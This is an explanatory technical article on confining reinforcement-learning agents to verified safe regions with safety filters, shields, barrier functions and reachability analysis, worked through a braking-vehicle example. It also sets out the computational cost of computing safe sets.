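# Confining learning agents to a verified safe region: safety subsystems that override actions, and what the restriction costs

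## Safe regions and failure states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Some trials do irreversible harm, such as flying a drone into a wall or overheating a chemical reactor. One family of safety designs therefore confines the agent to a safe region, the set of situations from which engineers have verified that it can still avoid such harm. A separate subsystem, the safety filter, can replace any action that would take the agent outside this region. The agent then can't use or learn about the situations it may not enter. Both the protection and this limitation depend on where the region's boundary lies and what the engineers can guarantee inside it.

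### The learning agent

A state describes everything about the agent and its surroundings that matters for what happens next. The state space is the set of all possible states, and its dimension is the number of variables needed to describe one. For a vehicle on a straight road, position and speed are enough. For two aircraft flying in formation at the same altitude, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on override systems, uses two position and two velocity coordinates for each aircraft, or eight variables in total. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state.

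The standard mathematical model of a learning agent and its environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't improve this prediction. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) write as E[Σ γᵗRₜ₊₁] in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. Here R is the reward at a step, and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

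The agent does not know the transition rule at first and can learn it only by acting. It therefore has to explore, which means taking actions that do not look best given what it knows. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that common exploration rules ignore danger. Epsilon-greedy exploration picks a random action some fraction of the time, and R-max treats whatever the agent has not yet tried as good. This does little harm in an Atari game, where the worst result is a lost score, but a robot helicopter can hit the ground. Amodei and colleagues suspected that cleverer exploration could do more damage, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may get into deeper trouble than one that acts at random.

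### Overrides, bounded exploration and trusted policies

In 2016, practitioners were already hard-coding agents to avoid catastrophes. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a learned policy flies a helicopter until it gets too close to the ground. Then a fixed routine takes over and, for instance, spins the propellers to gain height. They thought this approach worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them beforehand. They doubted that it would work for an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, where there may be more ways to fail than anyone can list.

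Two of the more general routes they sketched bear directly on confinement. The first is bounded exploration. If engineers know that part of the state space is safe, and that even the worst action there is recoverable or does limited harm, they can let the agent explore it freely. For example, a quadcopter can make mistakes well above the ground because a person or another policy has time to rescue it. The second is trusted policy oversight, which requires a policy that engineers trust and a model of the environment. The agent may take any action from which the trusted policy could recover, so it may dive towards the ground as long as that policy can still pull it out of the dive.

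These two ideas are closely related. The states from which a trusted policy can recover form a region, and a region can hardly be called safe unless some policy can keep the agent in it. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) therefore hold, in a review titled *The Safety Filter* that sets the main designs in a common framework, that every safety filter can be seen as relying on a fallback policy, the trusted policy that takes control when the filter intervenes.

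This only partly addresses the warning about hard-coding. Designers no longer have to work out by hand every situation that leads to a failure, but somebody still has to specify which outcomes count as failures, and the analysis leaves out any hazard that nobody thought of. The helicopter's fixed height threshold is a crude way to identify situations that lead to failure, since a height that is ample for hovering may be far too low in a fast descent.

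### States that have not failed and are already unsafe

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. Hsu and colleagues give as examples an autonomous vehicle that has left the highway, a drone that has fallen out of the sky, and a robotic prosthesis that has forced its user's joint past its range of motion. Some states outside the failure set are also unsafe, because momentum and limited actuators can make failure unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but the driver cannot stop it in time. Derajić (2026) calls such situations inevitable collision states in the doctoral dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, and Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call them irrecoverable in *Safe Reinforcement Learning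 by Imagining the Near Future*.

Calling a state safe is therefore a claim about the whole future, and nobody can check infinitely many steps individually. Controlled invariance replaces that check with a condition on a single step. Let f(x, u) be the state that follows state x when the agent takes action u, ignoring disturbances for now. A set Ω of states is controlled-invariant if there is a policy π such that f(x, π(x)) is in Ω for every x in Ω. Since the next state is also in Ω, the same policy keeps every later state there too. If Ω also contains no failure states, it is a safe region, a set in which some policy can keep the system forever without failure.

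The largest safe region is the maximal safe set, which control theorists also call the viability kernel. It contains every state from which the agent can still avoid failure forever, and therefore every other safe region. Engineers can seldom determine this set exactly, so they confine the agent to a certified region, the part of the set they have verified.

Finding some safe region is usually easy, but finding one large enough to work in is hard. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot standing still among fixed obstacles never collides with anything, but it may be of no use to its buyer. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

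Papers define "safe" differently. Eisele and colleagues call every state outside the failure set safe, and reserve "viable" for states from which some policy can avoid failure with high probability over a finite horizon. Hsu and colleagues, like Derajić, call a state safe only if failure can be avoided from it forever. This stricter sense is the one that matters for confinement.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

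One case is simple enough to work out by hand. A vehicle drives straight at a wall at speed v. Its distance from the wall is d, and its brakes can take off at most b metres per second of speed in each second. Under full braking it stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. No available action stops it sooner, and the approaching vehicle is therefore safe only if

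d ≥ v²/(2b).

A vehicle moving at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² takes two seconds and 10 m to stop. If it is 8 m from a wall, it has not crashed yet, but even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall about 1.1 seconds later at roughly 4.5 m/s. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance, so at 20 m/s the vehicle needs 40 m. The car doing 100 miles per hour has two feet in which to stop, but would need about 200 m with the same brakes.

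Derajić works through the same example for a robot and writes out its maximal safe set. The set contains every state in which the robot has not hit the wall and is standing still or moving away from it, and every state in which the robot is approaching the wall and d is at least v²/(2b). On a plot of distance against speed, the boundary for an approaching robot is a parabola.

Full braking keeps the approaching vehicle inside this set. During braking, the distance d and the stopping distance v²/(2b) both shrink at the rate v, so the margin between them stays constant until the vehicle stops. Full braking, followed by standing still, can therefore serve as the fallback policy.

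A rule based only on distance brakes too late at high speed and too early at low speed. If an override applies the brakes whenever the vehicle is within 10 m of the wall, a vehicle approaching at 20 m/s still hits the wall at about 17 m/s. At 1 m/s the vehicle could stop within 10 cm, but the override keeps it much farther away than necessary.

The delay between losing the last chance to stop and actually hitting the wall also complicates the most obvious alternative to confinement, which is to punish collisions through the reward. Thomas and colleagues worked out how large the punishment must be in a deterministic environment. They assume that failure follows within H steps of becoming unavoidable, and that an agent which has failed stays failed and receives −C at every step thereafter. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, an optimal policy prefers any safe action to any unsafe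 one as soon as

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C has to exceed about 0.11 when the delay H is 10, and about 1.7 when H is 100. But this result concerns an optimal policy, which an agent that is still learning does not have. Finding one requires knowing the transition rule. Thomas and colleagues point out that algorithms that learn without a model of what happens next typically have to run into some failures before they learn to avoid them.

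### Three kinds of guarantee

The braking calculation relied on knowing the exact braking force. In practice there are disturbances, which include wind, worn parts and errors in the model. The guarantees that designers offer against them differ considerably in strength.

A robust guarantee means that the state never enters the failure set, whatever disturbances occur, as long as each one stays within stated bounds. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) poses the wall problem for a vehicle whose braking strength is fixed but known only to lie within an interval. If that interval runs from 4 to 6 m/s², a robust design must assume 4 and allow 12.5 m for stopping from 10 m/s, even though the actual brakes may need only 8.3 m. This rules out a collision in every run where the braking strength is within the interval. On an icy road where the brakes manage only 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 25 m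 and the guarantee no longer applies. Hsu and colleagues answer the common complaint that such methods claim absolute safety by arguing that the methods establish the conditions under which a specified class of failures will not occur. They compare this to how developers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle must function correctly.

A probabilistic guarantee assumes a distribution of disturbances and requires the chance of avoiding failure to be at least 1 − δ. It permits a catastrophe on a single run, even when every assumption is correct. If δ is 0.01, a thousand runs may contain about ten failures. The period a limit covers matters as much as its size. A limit of one in a thousand on each step allows a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure over 1,000 independent steps. Eisele and colleagues state their guarantee for a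 finite number of steps because their model puts no bound on the noise, which rules out a guarantee for all time. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where occasional failures may be tolerable, but are much warier of them for cars. They worry that a statistical assessment tends to miss extreme events because they are rare, although how the car handles them may be crucial.

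Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker condition, the constrained Markov decision process. This adds a cost for undesirable behaviour to the ordinary model and requires the expected total cost of a run to stay within a budget. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a process with a maximum temperature. The condition limits the average cost over many runs, so the process may still overheat in a single run, and that run may exceed the budget as long as the others keep the average within it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, work through a case with a budget of 25. An agent that incurs no cost in 90 runs out of 100, and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten, meets the condition because its average cost is 10.

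Tetteh and Fleming also tested agents trained with five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, again with a budget of 25. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In every combination of algorithm and task they report, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of at least 4.4 times the budget. Most of these agents also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes, so the results are stronger evidence that the algorithms miss the limit than that the limit is lenient. The exception was constrained policy optimization on one task, where its average cost was 19 but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It collected only about a ninth of the reward that the best algorithms did. That comparison is based on three training runs.

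A strict enough limit on expected cost also limits the probability of failure. If each step in the failure set costs 1 and the expected total is at most δ, then the chance of any failure during the run is also at most δ, because every failed run costs at least 1. The converse does not hold. An agent that fails in one run out of a hundred, and then spends 100 steps in the failure set, has an expected cost of 1, the same as an agent that fails for a single step in every run. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two conditions are not equivalent, and they extend a training method for cost limits so that it also accepts probability limits.

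## How a safety filter checks and overrides actions

The safety filter has to enforce whichever guarantee the designers want while the system is running. It does this once per control cycle, in which the system reads the sensors, chooses an action and sends it to the motors or brakes. The filter takes the current state and the agent's proposed action as input and outputs the action that the machine executes. In a good design, the proposed and executed actions are the same most of the time.

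### Monitor, intervention and fallback

Hsu and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor, an intervention scheme, and a fallback policy that informs both. The monitor predicts what a proposed action would lead to and classifies the action as safe if the fallback policy could still protect the system afterwards. The intervention scheme determines what the machine does in place of an unsafe action, and many schemes hand control to the fallback policy.

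The vehicle approaching a wall in the earlier example can brake at 5 m/s². Its control cycle is 0.1 s. The sensors measure a speed of 10 m/s, and the agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The monitor calculates that the vehicle would travel 1.01 m during the cycle and end it at 10.2 m/s, and that full braking from that speed would take another 10.40 m. The filter therefore allows the action only if the wall is at least 11.41 m away. If the wall is 12 m away, the vehicle accelerates as proposed, but if it is 11.2 m away, the filter applies the brakes instead. The filter repeats this check every cycle with the new speed and distance.

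The monitor has to check the state that follows an action. A vehicle 11.2 m from the wall is safe, since it needs only 10 m to stop. If the monitor checked only the present state, it would allow the acceleration, and the vehicle would then need 10.40 m to stop but have only 10.19 m left.

### Why a check of one step protects every later step

Suppose the fallback can keep the system safe starting from its current state. The filter allows a proposed action only if the fallback could also keep the system safe starting from the next state. Otherwise, the filter uses the fallback's action, after which the fallback can continue to keep the system safe. Either way, the fallback works from the next state, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this argument by induction over what it calls recoverable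 states, which are all safe and which the system never leaves while following the fallback.

Hsu and colleagues reduce the argument to two conditions that cover a wide range of filters. Write Δ(x, u) for the monitor's output when the agent proposes action u in state x, with zero or more meaning that the action passes. The monitor is sound if

If Δ(x, u) ≥ 0, then x is not a failure state, and the fallback can keep the system safe starting from f(x, u, d) for every disturbance d within the stated bounds.

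The intervention scheme must then ensure that whenever the fallback's own action passes the monitor's check, the action the filter executes passes too, whatever the agent proposed. A filter that meets both conditions, and starts in a state where the fallback's action passes, keeps the system out of the failure set for all time. It may never use the fallback, since it only has to keep that option available.

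Neither condition depends on the agent's policy, so the proof holds even if the agent acts at random, contains a bug or changes its behaviour after every trial. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller, and that the verification gets no harder as that controller grows more complex. This makes the arrangement attractive for learning agents, whose policies change constantly and are very hard to verify.

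### The switch

The most direct design passes an action if even the worst next state stays in the safe region, and otherwise switches to the fallback. It needs a function V that measures how much safety margin a state has. V(x) is the smallest margin to the failure set that the system will ever have, starting from x, if the controller does its best and the disturbances do their worst. It is zero or positive exactly on the maximal safe set. The filter is then

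φ(x, u) = u, if min_d V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0;
φ(x, u) = π*(x), otherwise,

where π* is the policy that keeps V as high as possible. The minimum over d is where the robust guarantee enters. For the vehicle whose braking strength lies somewhere between 4 and 6 m/s², the acceleration at 10 m/s passes only about 14 m or more from the wall.

Hsu and colleagues call this the least restrictive filter because it overrides only the actions that would take the system directly out of the maximal safe set. V is difficult to compute because the computation grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space. In practice, the filter often keeps the system inside a smaller certified region and uses a simpler fallback.

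The idea of switching to a trusted controller is older than its use with learning agents. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described the Simplex design, which was meant to let factories and defence systems upgrade their control software while it was running. Many operators kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority's output. This did not protect against design errors. It also made upgrading difficult, because upgrading a minority of the copies had no effect, and a bug in an upgraded majority brought the system down.

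Simplex lets the controllers differ as long as each meets the same requirements. Sha and colleagues sorted the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs) and hazardous states between the two. A safety device is triggered when the plant leaves the operational states. A later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". A complex controller's command is safe to execute if the simple controller can stabilise the resulting state, even if nobody can tell whether the command is correct.

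Sha's main example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller was supposed to fly the aircraft only in conditions that the secondary controller could stabilise. The untrusted component can also be a person, such as a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, treats Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

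A learning agent can replace the complex controller. Sha still requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, and that the simple controller always runs on time and works correctly under every fault they have assumed.

### Barrier functions

A switch does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function allows the filter to act earlier and more gently. It is a smooth function h that is positive inside the certified region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

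dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the region, h is large and may fall quickly. As the system approaches the boundary, the permitted rate shrinks, and on the boundary h may not fall at all.

For many machines the rate of change of the state has the form p(x) + q(x)u, so the action u enters linearly. The filter can then choose the action closest to the agent's proposal by solving

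minimise ½‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(p(x) + q(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably enough for the filter to run in every control cycle.

For the braking vehicle, h can be the distance left over after a full stop, h = d − v²/(2b). If a is the acceleration towards the wall, h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b). With α(h) = c·h for some constant c, the condition becomes

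a ≤ b(c·h/v − 1).

The table shows what a vehicle moving at 10 m/s does when the agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², with b = 5 m/s² and c = 1 per second. Negative values mean braking.

| Distance to wall | Switch | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m | +2.0 m/s² | +2.0 m/s² |
| 20 m | +2.0 m/s² | 0 |
| 15 m | +2.0 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | +2.0 m/s² | −4.0 m/s² |
| 11.2 m | −5.0 m/s² | −4.4 m/s² |
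| 10 m | −5.0 m/s² | −5.0 m/s² |

The barrier function starts to intervene twice as far from the wall as the other filter, although both protect the same set of states. A larger c delays the intervention, so with c = 5 the vehicle could still coast at 12 m. But when the filter acts only once per cycle, c must also satisfy a condition that Hsu and colleagues give for discrete cycles, which here means staying below 1/0.1 = 10 per second.

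The filter therefore changes each action as little as possible under the chosen c, but it may not minimise the change to the agent's behaviour over a whole run. Finding a valid h for a complicated machine is also hard, particularly when its motors or brakes have limits.

### Simulating the fallback

Engineers must describe the safe region beforehand to use either V or h. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids this by checking only the state that the system is about to enter. The method needs a model of the system, a fallback policy, and a small set of states in which the fallback policy is known to keep the system safe indefinitely. These are typically resting states, such as a car at a standstill, a walking robot standing upright, or a quadcopter hovering.

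In each cycle, the filter simulates the agent's proposed action for one step, then simulates the fallback from the resulting state for up to N steps. If the simulated system reaches a resting state without a failure, the state after the agent's action is recoverable and the machine executes that action. If the simulation reaches a failure or runs out of steps, the machine executes the fallback's action. The computation per cycle grows only in proportion to N. Bastani notes that the filter can stop the simulation early when time is short and treat the state as unrecoverable, since using the fallback is always safe.

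When the fallback takes over, it keeps control only until one of the agent's proposals passes the check, so a running robot may slow down for a few steps without stopping. Bastani proves that the system stays safe if it starts in one of the resting states, behaves deterministically and is modelled exactly.

Bastani builds the fallback from two policies. A recovery policy brings the robot to rest, and an equilibrium policy keeps it there. With the equilibrium policy alone, only resting states would be recoverable, so the robot would never move. The recovery policy can be as simple as braking hard, or it can be trained with reinforcement learning. No one has to prove that it works everywhere, because the simulation tests it each time the filter checks an action. If the recovery policy would fail from some state, the filter blocks actions that lead there.

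A predictive safety filter goes further and searches for a new rescue plan in every cycle. In the version that Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, describe, it looks for a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that

minimises ‖u_proposed − u₀‖ subject to all predicted states avoiding failure and the last one lying in a known safe set.

The machine executes u₀ and discards the rest of the plan, which is needed only to prove that a way back exists. Searching for a plan can find ways back that a fixed fallback would miss, but it requires solving an optimisation problem many times a second.

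A single simulated path is not enough when there are disturbances. For bounded disturbances, Hsu and colleagues replace the path with the set of all states the system could reach under the fallback. The whole set must avoid failure and end up inside the resting set. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances.

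### Shields over a finite model

When the environment has a finite number of states and the agent a finite number of actions, engineers can compute the answer to every check in advance. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains the method with a drone that delivers parcels on a grid where some cells contain buildings. The paper treats the problem as a game in which the drone picks a direction and the wind may then push it into a neighbouring cell. A state belongs to the winning region if the drone can avoid the buildings forever, whatever the wind does. One cell lies outside this region because the wind can blow the drone into a building whether it flies north or east. The shield therefore has to block any move that could end in that cell.

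The winning region is the maximal safe set of the finite model, and the shield permits exactly those actions after which the drone is certain to be still inside it. There are two ways to apply it. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, which masks the others. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write these as

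pre(s) = {a : risk(s, a) ≤ δ};
post(s, a) = a if risk(s, a) ≤ δ, and g(s, a) otherwise.

Here risk(s, a) is the probability of eventually reaching a failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as safely as possible. The function g picks a permitted replacement, which might be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent values most. Setting δ to zero and assuming the worst case for the environment's behavior gives an absolute guarantee. A positive δ allows some probability of failure.

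Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, while replacement works with any algorithm but can distort what the agent learns about the action it proposed. In either case, the shield computes little while the agent is acting. Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates all the risks once, before training. A translation function then maps each observation to a state of the model, and the shield looks up the risks for that state.

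The shield's model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. In a demonstration by Koenighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver parcels while avoiding buildings and a second drone, which was modeled as trying to hit it. The delivery drone's destination affects its reward but not whether it hits a building, so the same shield works for every delivery. The agent with the shield never had a collision, during training or afterwards, while the agent without one learned to avoid collisions only after having many.

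### A learned safety layer

All four designs need a model of the environment, and one may not exist for a complicated machine. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) proposed an early solution for deep reinforcement learning, where the agent's policy is a neural network. They added a final layer that corrects the network's output, and used recorded data to learn the information that layer needs.

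The layer monitors safety signals, measurable quantities such as a temperature or the distance to an obstacle, each of which must stay below a limit C. (For a distance that must not get too small, the signal can be its negative.) A small neural network g estimates how sensitive the signal is to each component of the action:

next signal ≈ current signal + g(s)·a.

Because the prediction is linear in the action, the smallest sufficient correction has an exact formula. If μ is the action that the policy proposes and c is the current signal, the layer outputs

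a* = μ − λg(s), where λ = max{0, (g(s)·μ + c − C)/(g(s)·g(s))}.

If the predicted signal stays below the limit, λ is zero and the action goes through unchanged. The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time, which is reasonable for an object with one nearest wall.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without leaving a bounded area. For each task they trained g on 1,000 episodes of random actions, and a network with only ten hidden neurons was enough. The agent then learned without violations in all ten runs of each task. When they instead punished the agent for getting close to the boundary, violations occurred at each of the six punishment distances they tried.

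These results do not guarantee safety, because the layer predicts only one step ahead and has no verified fallback. To compensate, Dalal and colleagues set the limits inside the real boundary. In the ball tasks, where the area was one unit wide, correction began 0.1 units from the edge. The braking vehicle shows how much safety depends on this margin. At 10 m/s, full braking shortens the distance travelled in one 0.1 s cycle from 1 m to 97.5 cm. A layer that had to keep the vehicle half a metre from the wall, and that predicted the next step perfectly, would not brake until the vehicle was 1.5 m away, although stopping takes 10 m. The approach suits machines whose actions take effect quickly, and Dalal and colleagues presented it for such systems.

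### How the designs fail

A wrong model undermines all of them. For example, a filter might assume that a vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² when it can manage only 4. At 11.42 m from the wall, the filter would let the vehicle accelerate, and the vehicle would then hit the wall at about 4.6 m/s even if it braked fully in every later cycle. The recursive argument guarantees safety only if the vehicle can brake as hard as the model assumes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note that Simplex handles faulty software well but may stop working when physical damage changes how the machine responds. Their modified design adds a monitor for such uncertainty and a more robust trusted controller. Koenighofer and colleagues similarly warn that although a shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision", it can't ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle.

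If the monitor tests the fallback accurately, a weak fallback makes the system restrictive rather than unsafe. A fallback that brakes at only 2 m/s² would require 27 m of clear road, instead of 11.41 m, before a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s could accelerate. Too short a simulation also restricts the system. If the filter simulates only 15 braking steps, or 1.5 s, it can never confirm a stop from more than 7.5 m/s, so it will hold the vehicle to that speed even with no obstacles nearby. Hsu and colleagues observe that model predictive shielding becomes as permissive as the ideal switch if it has the best possible fallback and aims for the maximal safe set. According to Pranger and Könighofer, *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses the weakness of a fixed fallback by replacing it with a planner that pursues the task as well as safety.

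Resting states can also be unstable. A pole balanced exactly upright stays there in theory, but the slightest disturbance tips it over. For such cases, Bastani adds a controller that balances the system and verifies a region around the resting point where that controller works.

When sensor readings arrive late, the filter checks a state that the system has already left. If the distance reading is 0.2 s old, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s is 2 m closer to the wall than the filter assumes. With a reading of 11.5 m, the filter allows the acceleration even though the real distance is 9.5 m, already too short to stop. To correct for this, the filter must check every state consistent with the readings and require the fallback to work from all of them. Hsu and colleagues apply this to a robot in an unmapped building. Their filter treats all unseen space as occupied and lets the robot move only if it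 can stop within the space known to be free. A vehicle that sees 10 m ahead could then hold a steady speed of at most about 9.5 m/s. Their proof assumes that nothing else in the building moves, so it doesn't cover a person who steps out from behind a door.

Rapid switching, or chattering, happens when an agent keeps proposing actions that would take the system out of the safe region. For example, if the agent starts 11.2 m from the wall at 10 m/s and proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² in every cycle, the switch brakes fully for four cycles, lets the vehicle accelerate for one, and then brakes for sixteen more. The vehicle stays safe, but the ride would be uncomfortable for passengers. In other machines, the commands can alternate much faster.

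Wabersich and colleagues compared filters on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at its base must keep nearly upright. The incoming commands applied full torque for six seconds, reversing direction every two. A simple switch with a small certified region chattered badly. A switch based on a close approximation of the maximal safe set intervened less often and chattered less. The barrier function removed the chattering, although its region was smaller than that approximation. A predictive filter with a horizon of 20 steps was smooth and permissive, but needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than the others.

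They also calculated what an ideal filter would do if it were given every future command in advance. It overrode the commands for about the first 1.8 seconds and then let the rest through unchanged. A real filter can't do this, because it receives only the current command. The usual fix for chattering is to keep the fallback in control for a minimum time once it takes over. The chattering continues if this time is too short, but the agent is rarely in control if it is too long.

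### When the system is already outside

The recursive argument guarantees that a system stays in the certified region only if it starts in a state where the fallback works. It doesn't guarantee that the filter can bring the system back if a gust beyond the assumed bounds has pushed it out, or if the operator switched the filter on too late.

Leaving the small set of resting states is harmless by comparison. A moving car is always outside that set, and the filter ensures that it can get back. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) takes this approach using a model learned from data. The agent stays in control as long as the filter calculates that the system can recover within a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, a backup controller drives the system back into a verified set. The method assumes that the backup controller and the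 verified set are already available.

Barrier functions can also help after the system leaves the certified region. Wabersich and colleagues note that h is negative there, so the condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h) forces h to rise, which pulls the system back towards the boundary. This works only if the system has a strong enough action available. Suppose engineers certified the vehicle's region for brakes of 4 m/s², and the vehicle is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, half a metre too close. With c = 1, the condition requires braking at 4.2 m/s², and if the real brakes can deliver 5, the vehicle returns to the region. At 8 m and the same speed, the vehicle can't stop before it hits the wall. A barrier function built for brakes of 5 m/s² would require 6 there, so the quadratic program has no solution.

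Shields need a separate rule for states where no action is permitted. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or else the safest action available. Pranger and Könighofer's software automatically limits the agent to the safest available actions. For example, a drone in a cell where every move might end in a building may take only the moves with the lowest probability of a crash, even if that probability is far above the designers' limit.

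## Computing the safe region, and why the work grows with the state space

Most of these filters need either a safe region or a function V that describes one. A line of algebra was enough to find both for the braking vehicle, but few machines are that simple, and engineers usually have to compute the region numerically. The standard exact method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It handles nonlinear machines, limited actuators and bounded disturbances, and in principle it finds the maximal safe set, but at about six state variables the computation takes too much memory and time to be practical.

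### A game against the worst disturbance

The method starts from a margin function ℓ(x), which is negative in the failure set and zero or positive everywhere else. For the car approaching a wall, ℓ can be the distance d. This function measures only the current distance, so the car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour still has a positive margin.

The value V, the smallest margin the system will ever have against the worst disturbances, adds the future. To find it, the computation looks a fixed number of steps K ahead and works backwards. No future remains at the last step, so V(x, K) = ℓ(x). For every earlier step k, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, give the rule

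V(x, k) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d), k+1) }.

The inner part is a two-player game in which the controller chooses the action u to maximize the next value, and the disturbance then chooses d to minimize it. A controller that wins against this worst-case disturbance is safe in any wind within the assumed bounds. The outer minimum keeps track of the worst moment so far, because reaching a good position later doesn't undo an earlier collision.

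With no look-ahead, the value for the vehicle that is 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² is 8. With a one-second horizon, full braking leaves the vehicle 0.5 m short of the wall, so the state appears safe. At 1.2 seconds the value drops to −0.4, and from two seconds onwards it stays at −2, because the vehicle needs two more metres to stop. A one-second horizon would therefore have put this state in the safe region, even though the vehicle cannot avoid hitting the wall.

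If the failure set doesn't change over time, the set of states with non-negative value shrinks towards the maximal safe set as the horizon grows. The values eventually stop changing. For a system without disturbances, *CrossSafe* (2026) writes the equation they then satisfy as V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max_u V(f(x, u))}. Taking the action that achieves the maximum in each state is the best possible fallback policy, so one computation yields both the region and the controller that keeps the system inside it.

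Disturbances shrink the safe region. At 11 m and 10 m/s, the value is +1 if the brakes decelerate at exactly 5 m/s², but −1.5 if the deceleration could be anywhere between 4 and 6 m/s².

In continuous time the rule becomes a differential equation, which gives the method its name:

min{ ℓ(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0.

Here f is the rate at which the state changes. At each state, one of the two terms is zero. Either the margin is smallest now, so V = ℓ, or it will be smallest later, and V stays constant while both players play optimally.

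### What a grid costs

A computer can't store V for infinitely many states, so the standard solvers choose points along the range of each variable and store one number for each combination of points, called a cell. The table shows the memory and time this takes with 100 points per variable and four bytes per number. The last column assumes the speed of the solver in Weekly and Bayen's *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026), which was written for a single workstation graphics card. That solver takes 0.22 seconds on a four-variable problem with 51 points per variable, or 6.8 million cells, so it processes about 30 million cells per second.

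| Variables | Cells | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes | 3 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes | 9 hours |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 40,000 terabytes | 10 years |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes | 1 billion years |

The longer times are underestimates, because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps and no graphics card has enough memory for the lower rows. Each additional variable multiplies the work by 100, so a computer that is 100 times faster can handle only one more variable at the same resolution. Researchers call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

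A coarser grid helps a little. With 30 points per variable, six variables need 729 million cells, or about 3 gigabytes. But 30 points along a 100 m corridor are more than 3 m apart, and eight variables would still need 2.6 terabytes. In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) put the practical limit of the grid method at six variables. The two-aircraft formation in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues has eight, and a drone has at least twelve, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation.

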